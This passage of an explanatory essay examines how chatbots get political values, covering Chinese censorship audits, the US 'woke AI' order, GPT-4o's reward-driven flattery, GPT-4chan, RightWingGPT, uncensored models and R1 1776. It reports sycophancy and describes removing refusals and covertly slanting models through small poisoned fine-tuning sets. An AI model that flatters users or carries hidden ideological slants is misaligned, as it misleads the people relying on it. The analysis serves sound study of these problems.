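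In the study's broadest comparison, Liu and colleagues expected Chinese models to differ from American ones more on political requests than on other harmful requests. The extra difference they found was well within what chance could produce, and leaving out two permissive American models eliminated it. The matched requests are therefore much better evidence than any national average.

Researchers disagree about whether users can avoid the restrictions by switching languages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1 gave accurate, detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but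 refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese. However, *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three Chinese chatbots treated questions on about 30 topics nearly the same in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin.

These findings may not conflict. A chatbot on its maker's website can have filters that a downloaded copy of the model lacks, and results also depend on the model and topic. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test about Taiwan's sovereignty, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English. R1's visible reasoning included the line "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". Governments disagree about Taiwan's status, so these scores measure closeness to Beijing's position more than accuracy.

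When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, the models more often deflected without openly refusing, for instance by sending the user to an official channel. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Partly because of this, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. An audit that counts only refusals would make a model look more open in Chinese than it is.

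The American government's figures need some care because it has an interest in the result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones did. The announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary, whose department ran the tests, as saying that "American AI dominates". The finding agrees with the academic work. CAISI seems to have lost interest in the subject since then, as neither its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has any results on censorship.

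The Chinese state also influences models that it does not regulate. Waight and colleagues (2026) found that state-coordinated media has entered these models' training data and can shift their answers. Osmonbekov reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (2026) that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Such training data could explain this slant, which OpenAI and Anthropic presumably did not choose.

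### The American order on "woke AI"

The American government has intervened more recently and much more narrowly. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It restricts only what federal agencies may buy, so companies can still offer the public any chatbot they like. One of its examples was an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. Google's Gemini had done this in 2024, after Google tuned it to show a wide range of people.

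GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains the order's two conditions. A "truth-seeking" model gives accurate, evidence-based answers and acknowledges uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the developer has not intentionally built political judgements into the model, though users may still ask for them.

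*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) quotes the White House order as excluding models with "ideological biases or social agendas", including "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Few people would object to either of the order's conditions in the abstract, but the order singles out one side's ideas as bias, so it has already chosen the reference point for judging bias.

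The restriction to intentional bias also has odd results. xAI deliberately instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, which the second condition seems to forbid, although xAI could reply that it had published the instruction. If a model leans left only because its developer rewarded kind and fair answers, the condition would seem to allow it because nobody intended the lean, even though critics of "woke" chatbots mostly complain about this kind of bias.

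The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues purchasing rules for federal agencies, issued guidance on the order in December 2025. The seven-page memo relies on transparency from vendors, according to Kraus's *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The Department of Energy's May 2026 letter, *Unbiased AI Principles*, requires both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

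An agency will learn about a model largely from the vendor's documents. The guidance directs agencies not to force vendors to disclose model weights, as Government Executive (2025) reports, and it allows for resellers having less information than the original developer. Free open-source models are exempt, but OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) advises agencies to check them before use. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get only weak scrutiny.

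That is a serious weakness, because a vendor's documents might include the system prompt but could easily leave out the guidance given to human raters, which in xAI's case was more openly political than the prompt. It is also hard to tell whether the order has changed any model, since a company could satisfy much of it with paperwork, without changing a model's weights.

It is hard to tell from the word "customised" whether a model's values have been changed. The Defense Department's versions of ChatGPT and Grok, for example, could have the same politics as the public versions or different ones. In February 2026, a month after Hegseth's announcement about Grok, OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The announcement dealt with secure hosting and keeping government data separate, neither of which requires a change in the model's values. There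 is even less information about Grok, since xAI had by then stopped updating its published prompts.

### Characters that developers declare

Anthropic and OpenAI publish descriptions of the character they want their models to have. The 2023 version of Anthropic's document, which it calls a constitution, was a list of principles, some based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long essay, written mainly for Claude, that explains why Anthropic wants it to have certain values. On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on contested issues to itself.

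OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, resembles a rulebook with worked examples. Under the spec, when instructions conflict, OpenAI's rules take priority over those of the business running the product, and the business's instructions take priority over the user's. It also instructs the model not to pursue its own agenda or flatter people.

Such a document affects a model's weights only if the developer turns it into training data. Anthropic described one way to do this, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, the model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the written principles, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Those choices determine the reward in the next round of training.

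For example, a first draft might answer the question about the biggest threat to western civilisation with "low fertility". Under a principle about balance, the criticism would be that the draft presents a contested judgement as a fact, and the rewritten answer might set out several threats and explain why people rank them differently. After training on many thousands of such examples, the model tends to give the second kind of answer without seeing the principle. Anthropic has since extended the approach, and Claude models now help write training material about the constitution.

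This method reduces the need for human raters, whose politics can influence their ratings. It still relies on human judgement because people at Anthropic write the principles. The model that applies them also has biases.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during post-training the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it agrees with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Because the character described in the Model Spec competes with other goals, the balance between them affects the model's behavior as much as the document does.

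Meta stated a narrower goal when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It wanted a model that could explain both sides of a dispute. It said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and it blamed the text available on the internet. Meta claimed that Llama 4 refused fewer questions on such topics than Llama 3.3 and showed a strong political lean about half as often, at a rate comparable to Grok's.

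Meta did not explain how it made the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it altered the training text, the example answers or the rewards. A model can also answer every question and still favour one side, so fewer refusals do not show that it has become less biased. But Meta did tell users which way it was trying to move the model.

### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was more than a problem of tone because some people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

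OpenAI traced the problem to post-training. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

As an invented example, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The honest answer wins if only the main signal counts. If the two count equally, the honest answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training pushes the model towards flattery. With these scores, the switch happens once the thumbs signal makes up more than a third of the total weight, even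 if nobody wants a flattering model and the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

A thumbs-up also records a user's immediate reaction. A user may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant and feel differently after investing in it. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

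OpenAI's checks before release failed for related reasons. Its standard tests of model behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just used to train the model. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

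OpenAI fixed the model using two of the methods described earlier. Late on Sunday 27 April, it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account is more candid than xAI's post-mortem of Grok's antisemitic posts, but it has a similar gap. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is a plausible but unconfirmed main cause.

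### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT later offered a choice of personalities. One of them, called Nerdy, led OpenAI's models to mention goblins often.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the investigation include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

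This time it had a clue in the Nerdy personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins roughly 80 times as often as other responses did. The personality's system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would acknowledge the world's strangeness, which explained some of the mentions but not why they had become more common from one model to the next.

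OpenAI then compared training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words. The company had meant to reward playfulness, but the reward also favored metaphors about goblins.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A model has one set of weights for all its personalities, and nothing in the training confined the habit to one of them. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that earlier models wrote, and OpenAI thinks this made the habit worse because those answers mentioned goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many such mentions,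 along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This is better evidence than OpenAI had for the flattery, because it includes a direct comparison of rewards and a record of the habit spreading during training. It would be stronger if OpenAI had also trained a model without the Nerdy reward and shown that it did not develop the goblin habit.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI used a written instruction instead, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for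 creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

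## What have hobbyists and third parties done with models they could retrain?

OpenAI could withdraw the Nerdy personality because it controlled every copy of its models. But people outside the big developers can also retrain chat models, either by downloading open weights or by paying a developer to fine-tune a closed model. The best-known results are a model that writes like an extremist message board, a right-wing answer to ChatGPT, a large family of models that don't refuse requests, and a Chinese model that discusses Tiananmen.

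Some of these projects had few trained values to overturn because they started with base models that had not been trained as assistants.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open base model from the research group EleutherAI, on 3.3 million threads from /pol/. This is the anonymous forum 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racism and antisemitism are routine. The threads dated from 2016 to 2019 and came from a dataset that academics had published to help others study 4chan. Development took roughly three months, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022).

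GPT-J could already predict how a document would continue, and fine-tuning shifted its predictions towards what a /pol/ user would write next, so Kilcher did not have to write any opinions for it to learn. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, tried the demo four times with harmless text. In *Decision to Post*, a thread she opened as KCramer, she reported that one reply was a single racial slur and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

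Kilcher then let nine bots running the model post on /pol/ for 24 hours without identifying them as bots. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), they wrote about 15,000 posts, which Kilcher put at more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. Each bot averaged more than one post a minute. Users became suspicious, partly because someone in the Seychelles seemed to be posting in every thread. After users worked out what was happening, Kilcher adjusted the bots and ran them again. The total reached about 30,000 posts within a few days.

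Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical imaging researcher, objected that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, since Kilcher had exposed people to hateful material without their knowledge or consent. Liang and Reich (2022), both professors at Stanford, wrote a public statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most prominent scientists, and two of the researchers who compiled the /pol/ dataset. Liang and Reich acknowledged that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but they objected that Kilcher had posted the output deceptively among real people.

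Kilcher called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said his bots were milder than the typical 4chan user, that he had limited how long they ran, and that he had not released the code that made them post. He also challenged his critics to name one concrete harm people could not already cause with GPT-J, with an older model or with a list of swear words.

That challenge is less reasonable than it sounds, because the bots posted on an anonymous board, where nobody could have traced their effect on a reader within a few days. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for an example. Kurenkov points out that GPT-J would need further work before it reliably produced such text, and Kilcher had done that work for everyone. Kilcher also defended the release as useful for research, which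 is hard to reconcile with the claim that it added nothing to what people could already do.

His main evidence that GPT-4chan had research value was its score on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. It scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3, but Kurenkov explains why this means very little. In the multiple-choice version, all these models did worse than random guessing because they had learned popular myths and chose them. If each question has four options, a model that has learned the myths might get 20% right, while random guessing gets 25%, so a model can improve its score by losing what it learned. In the written version, an irrelevant answer counts as truthful as long as it asserts nothing false.

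Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, is less critical of Kilcher on this point and counts exposing a poor benchmark as a real contribution. Kilcher later said he had meant to show that the test was flawed, but Kurenkov found no sign that he had presented the result that way at the time.

Hugging Face, the website where Kilcher had posted the weights, at first left the model up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, disapproved of the experiment but cited Kilcher's clear warnings and the model's value to researchers. After more complaints, the company rushed out a feature for restricting access, then blocked downloads altogether. Staff explained in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion with Kilcher, that the block was indefinite because they could find no licence or access check that would guarantee the model was used only for research. They also acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted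 them weeks before the release and that they should have asked him to wait.

The block came too late to contain the model, which people had already downloaded more than 1,400 times. Some had posted copies elsewhere.

GPT-4chan is weak evidence about how firmly training fixes a chat model's values, because its base model, GPT-J, had never been trained as an assistant. It does show that a person can give a model a consistent and extreme persona without writing a description of that persona, if enough people have already written in it.

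### RightWingGPT and its counterparts

In February 2023, ten months before his political test of Grok drew Musk's promise of "immediate action", David Rozado fine-tuned Davinci, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, to have the opposite politics to ChatGPT. He half-jokingly named the result RightWingGPT. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his description of the views he wanted, which included support for the traditional family and Christian morality, opposition to legalising drugs, and a preference for low taxes and little regulation.

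Rozado built the training set from 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests and 489 longer answers to political questions and comments, according to his description quoted in *The Crazy Years*, a Scanalyst forum post. He then used another OpenAI model to reword both the questions and the answers, which expanded the set to 5,282 pairs, or about six for each original. Rewording presumably helps because a model that sees six versions of an argument for lower taxes is less likely to memorise one sentence and more likely to learn the position.

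Trying out, training and testing the system cost less than $300 in computing, according to Scanalyst. Rozado couldn't afford to host the model for the public, so he offered access to researchers instead.

On a chart with left and right along one axis and libertarian and authoritarian along the other, RightWingGPT fell in the right-authoritarian corner, roughly mirroring ChatGPT's position in the left-libertarian corner.

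This is weaker evidence of a new outlook than it looks, because answers to political tests made up a large part of the original training set. A model can get the intended result on such a test by learning the expected answers. Rozado also published conversations with RightWingGPT, which are further from the training material, but he chose which ones to show. Researchers have since studied this kind of fine-tuning in controlled experiments.

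In a later, broader study, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, and most scored left of centre on most of the tests. Base models did not show the same lean, but they often answered incoherently. In his own summary of the paper, Rozado calls the base-model results suggestive but inconclusive.

The same paper introduced three custom models, LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT. Rozado fine-tuned each on material suited to its intended place on the political spectrum, and reported that this took only modest amounts of data and computing. LeftWingGPT is evidence that the first experiment didn't work just because Davinci was unusually easy to push to the right. DepolarizingGPT suggests that a developer can use the same method to aim for moderation.

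Rozado concludes that fine-tuning plays a critical role in giving models their politics. His three models show that fine-tuning can shift a model's politics, but not that it explains ChatGPT's lean, which could have other causes. The contrast between base models and chat models is better evidence on that question, but it relies on the base models' incoherent answers.

The researcher who built RightWingGPT said he did it to warn people. Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems* relays a March 2023 press report that said independent programmers could use the same method to build chatbots for their own political ends. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from such work, which is that if cheap fine-tuning can make a model moderate, the leftward lean of most chatbots is not inevitable.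 Both readings are fair, since fine-tuning costs the same in either political direction.

### The argument over "uncensored" models

Many hobbyists want a model that doesn't refuse requests, rather than one with a new ideology. These "uncensored" models answer requests that ChatGPT would decline, some harmless and some plainly dangerous. A model's tendency to refuse is easy to remove, and even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken it.

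Eric Hartford, who makes a popular series of such models called Dolphin, published the movement's best-known defence, *Uncensored Models*. He starts by asking whose morals a model should have. Many open models learned to behave like assistants from text that ChatGPT had written, and Hartford observes that they therefore picked up the outlook OpenAI had given ChatGPT. He describes that outlook as generally in line with American popular culture and law, with a progressive political bias. People in other countries, or with other politics, had no say in it.

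Hartford also sees no reason why a model running on his own computer should decide whether to answer him, since a toaster or a knife does what its owner wants. Finally, he says that anyone who wants to give a model their own values needs one that doesn't already have somebody else's.

The premise about morals is sound, because somebody has to decide what a model will refuse, and for most models that person works for an American or Chinese company. But removing refusals does not solve the problem Hartford describes. If a model learned its opinions from ChatGPT's answers, it will probably keep them after it stops refusing. It will write a speech that ChatGPT would have declined to write, but may still lean left when asked about taxes. A model that complies with every request also has a built-in value, which is obedience to the user.

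Ownership is a good argument for letting adults take their own risks, but a much weaker one when the request concerns someone else. Hartford could reply that the law punishes people who misuse knives and leaves the knives alone, and that it should treat models the same way. That reply is more convincing for things people could easily do without the model than for cases where a refusal would have denied them knowledge they lacked.

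Hartford also published a reply to his own argument, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He asked GPT-4 to argue the other side because he expected it to be more civil than his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery". GPT-4's civility was presumably a product of the kind of training he was criticising. He found merit on both sides but judged his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct".

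Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, made a more practical criticism. Developers were releasing models such as Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored with a note that they were demonstrations and could produce harmful output. The newsletter predicted that people would put such models into real products anyway once they became good enough. It proposed adding tests of bias, fairness or alignment to the public leaderboards that rank open models. Developers could still remove refusals, but the tests would let users see what had changed.

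The models did become more capable. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, and about a week later DailyAI reported that Hartford had a Dolphin version ready, which would answer questions about making drugs or robbing a bank. DailyAI says the model's alignment was "completely removed", but also that Hartford had trained the base model. If so, there was little alignment to remove, and Hartford had built an assistant without adding any.

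It is hard to say how many uncensored models exist. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which he calls the first large-scale analysis of these models, Sokhansanj collected 8,608 model repositories from Hugging Face and searched them for models that people had adapted to get around safeguards. The figure is therefore the number of repositories he examined, not a count of uncensored models. He describes the number of adapted models as growing. He also tested a selection of them on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions, so his study covers what the models do as well as what their makers call them.

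A count of repositories would be a poor measure of use. One popular model may have far more users than a thousand obscure ones, and people who run a model at home leave no public record of what they ask it.

### R1 1776

In February 2025, Perplexity, the company whose technology runs Truth Social's search tool, released a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model with censorship in its weights. Perplexity trained the new version to answer the questions the original avoided, named it R1 1776 after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, and let anyone download it.

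Perplexity had a commercial reason to do this. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* explains that R1 came close to the best American reasoning models at much lower cost. But an American search company could hardly sell a product that avoided questions about China. eWeek quotes Perplexity's complaint that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

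Perplexity described the training in a blog post. According to the summary in the software directory There's AI For That, *R1 1776* (2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected around 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and then trained R1 on answers that included written-out reasoning. R1 works through a problem in text before it answers. If the training examples lacked reasoning that led to an open answer, the model might learn to write several paragraphs about the One China principle and then give a frank answer.

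To measure success, Perplexity put together more than 1,000 test questions on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*, the company also tested mathematics and reasoning, a sensible precaution because retraining a model on one subject can damage its abilities in others.

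Perplexity's censorship test measures whether the model evades questions. It does not measure whether the model is "unbiased, accurate, and factual", as Perplexity describes it. A model that answered every question about China with confident falsehoods, or with the American government's talking points, could get a perfect score. Perplexity also wrote the questions, chose the judges and had a product to sell.

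A stricter test would use matched requests, as Liu and colleagues did with Chinese models. If the retraining only removed censorship, R1 1776 should criticise China as readily as it criticises other countries for the same conduct. If it criticised China more readily, Perplexity would have replaced one slant with another. The test would also need to check answers for accuracy and count deflections as well as refusals.

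R1 1776 is still more direct evidence of how firmly trained values hold than GPT-4chan or RightWingGPT. DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to follow the Chinese government's line, and within weeks of its release Perplexity tried to reverse that training without DeepSeek's help. By Perplexity's own account, though, this took more than deleting a rule.

### Cheap to make and hard to recall

None of these people had to pay for pretraining, so their budgets could be small. Building a leading model from scratch now costs roughly a million times what Rozado spent on computing. Kilcher used a free model and a free dataset. Perplexity is a well-funded company, but it also started with a model that someone else had pretrained. Vee asks whether the people who supplied what Kilcher used share responsibility for GPT-4chan, including the academics who published the /pol/ posts and the site that hosted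 the model. Two of those academics signed the statement against Kilcher, so they evidently thought he was at fault.

Altered models are documented unevenly. Kilcher's documentation was among the best, and his model card, the page that describes a model's contents and limits, warned plainly about racism and antisemitism. Many other altered models come with little more than a name and a short disclaimer. In 2025, Sokhansanj wrote that there was still little empirical evidence on how people alter open models and pass them on. Kilcher also worked outside any university or company, so no ethics board had authority over him. Vee doubts that there is a single "AI community" whose norms he could have broken, because a few hundred professionals had signed a letter that in effect addressed thousands or even millions of amateurs.

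Unlike the other models in this section, RightWingGPT couldn't be passed around, because OpenAI never released Davinci's weights and Rozado's version existed only on OpenAI's servers. The maker of an open-weights model loses control of it once someone downloads it. Hugging Face could block its own copy of GPT-4chan, but a commenter in the same discussion, who claimed to represent a California company, later announced plans to make extra backups of controversial models.

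People can also repeat the work without a copy of GPT-4chan. A hobbyist who thought it had no serious successor trained two new models on 4chan posts, mostly from 2023, using newer base models from Meta and Mistral. This time the training data left out /pol/. Hugging Face's *GPT4chan Series Release* gives the maker's reasons, including that it is fun to talk to an imitation of 4chan and get instant replies.

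## How does training on opinions change a model's opinions?

Rozado trained RightWingGPT on a long list of political questions, each followed by a right-leaning answer. This works because a chat model's opinions are probabilistic. If a thousand people ask a model the same question, it will give some answers more often than others, and training changes how often it gives each one.

Suppose a model is asked many times whether the law should require a background check for every gun sale. It argues for the checks 70% of the time, and 30% of the time it gives the right-leaning answer that they would burden lawful owners. A developer who wants the right-leaning answer more often can train the model to imitate examples of it, or let the model write its own answers and reward the right-leaning ones.

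### Learning from example answers

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually a likely one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a question and a finished answer, such as "No, it would burden lawful owners". Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each token of that answer more probable, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens.

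It does this by reducing a number called the loss. For one example answer,

loss = −log p(first token) − log p(second token) − … − log p(last token)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token. If the model gives "No" a probability of 30%, that token adds 1.20 to the loss, but at 90% it adds only 0.11. The pressure on the model falls too. Each training step raises the score behind the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.7 when "No" has a probability of 30% and 0.1 once it has reached 90%. The first examples therefore change the model much more than later ones that repeat the same view.

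Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so training that makes "No" a more likely opening makes other openings less likely. The probability of "Yes" falls the most, but "It depends" and "I'd rather not take a side" also become less likely, even though the developer may not have meant to discourage them.

The rest of the answer probably needs less training than the first word. Once the model has written "No", it can write fairly good arguments against background checks without further training, because its pretraining text contained many of them. Fine-tuning mainly has to make the model answer "No", which may be why a few hundred examples can be enough.

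### Learning from rewards

In preference training, raters compare two of the model's answers to the same question, and the developer trains a separate reward model to give each answer a score, called a reward, that predicts the raters' choices. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's and exp is the exponential function. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 55% when A's reward is 0.2 higher.

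If the developer simply maximised the reward, the model might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number called beta sets how heavy the penalty is. The best possible result of this trade-off has an exact formula:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, is meant to produce the same result by training directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model.

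Suppose the right-leaning answer on background checks has a reward advantage of 0.2 and beta is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 30:70 to about 222:70, so the model gives the right-leaning answer 76% of the time instead of 30%.

If raters prefer the right-leaning answer only 55 times in 100, that answer gets an advantage of 0.2, so a slight lean among the raters can become a strong lean in the model. The strength of the model's lean depends on beta, which sets how heavily training penalises change. With the same raters, the model gives the right-leaning answer 54% of the time when beta is 0.2 and 96% of the time when beta is 0.05. This is one reason it is hard to judge from xAI's instructions to its tutors how far they moved Grok. Outsiders would need to know how the instructions changed the tutors' choices and what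 beta xAI used.

The effect also depends on how often the original model gave the answer. If it did so once in a thousand attempts, the same reward would raise the rate to about seven in a thousand. In practice, the model might never write that answer during training, so nobody could reward it. Preference training is good at strengthening views a model already expresses sometimes, while training on example answers works better for introducing views it almost never expresses. The formula describes a perfectly trained model, which real training only approximates.

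### Why retraining is cheap

A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights, and a model has hundreds of matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the computer must also track how each one has been changing, so full fine-tuning takes several times more memory than running the model.

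Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of changes, which the model adds to the original weights. The two thin matrices contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original 16.8 million. The rank here is 16, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more numbers.

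Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, used this method at rank 16 to give models of up to 8 billion weights new political positions. They trained on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory and made the models fit by compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each, so that 8 billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Because the add-on is separate from the model, a hobbyist can share it as a small file, and anyone who removes it gets the original model back.

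### Training on one topic, testing on another

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained models on one political topic and tested them on others. This avoided the overlap between training and test questions that weakened Rozado's result. The models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, are now several generations old, so the exact numbers are only of historical interest.

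Chen and colleagues began with survey questions from the Pew Research Center and had GPT-4 write more, for a total of about 6,000 on six topics. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question without naming either side. For each experiment, the researchers chose one topic, removed questions that also touched on the others, and fine-tuned a model on up to about 1,000 of the remaining questions with answers from one side. Finally, GPT-4 labelled the retrained model's answers as left, right or neutral. Three human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

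The table shows the share of GPT-3.5's answers that GPT-4 labelled right-leaning, before and after training on right-leaning answers about race. The last column shows the same share for the answers GPT-4 wrote to be right-leaning.

| Topic tested | Before training | After training on race | Answers written to be right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 32.9% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Economy and inequality | 9.1% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
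| Gender and sexuality | 2.4% | 54.4% | 42.7% |
| Immigration | 30.5% | 82.4% | 87.7% |
| Science | 4.8% | 40.5% | 35.0% |

The science result looks modest because even GPT-4's own right-leaning answers about science were mostly labelled neutral when GPT-4 rated them, as the last column shows. This is presumably because many questions about science don't divide people neatly. Compared with that column, GPT-3.5 moved about as far as it could on all five topics without seeing any examples about them. This is ideological generalisation, a shift in opinions on many subjects after training on one.

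Llama-2-7B was less consistent. Training it on right-leaning answers about immigration reduced its share of right-leaning answers about guns from 46.1% to 26.9%, and neutral answers made up nearly all of the difference.

Chen and colleagues also considered whether the models had only picked up conservative-sounding phrases that GPT-4 was good at recognising. They gave the retrained models the 62 statements of the Political Compass and had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, label the answers. On a scale from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right), the right-trained versions of GPT-3.5 moved right by 0.63 to 0.89. The right-trained versions of Llama-2 moved right by only 0.03 to 0.34, although left-trained versions moved left by at least 0.52. The evidence for a general shift to the right is therefore strong for GPT-3.5 but quite weak for Llama-2.

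Some of these shifts took surprisingly few examples. Training Llama-2 on just 100 left-leaning examples about gender made its answers on race and the economy almost entirely left-leaning, and another 400 examples added little. This would be expected if training changes a model less as the wanted answer becomes more probable. A hundred right-leaning examples moved answers on the same two topics well to the right but had almost no effect on immigration. Chen and colleagues also hid 1,000 slanted examples among 52,000 ordinary ones, about 2% of the total, and the model still shifted substantially. A developer could easily overlook such a small share of slanted examples in a training file.

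Chen and colleagues' claim that larger models are easier to shift is less convincing. It rests on four models, and they had to assume that GPT-3.5, which shifted most, was also the largest, since OpenAI has not published its size. The fairest comparison is between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, which Meta trained on the same data, and the larger one shifted less. They attribute this to its stronger initial leftward lean, which is possible, but it means the two models differed in more than size.

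### Five positions instead of two

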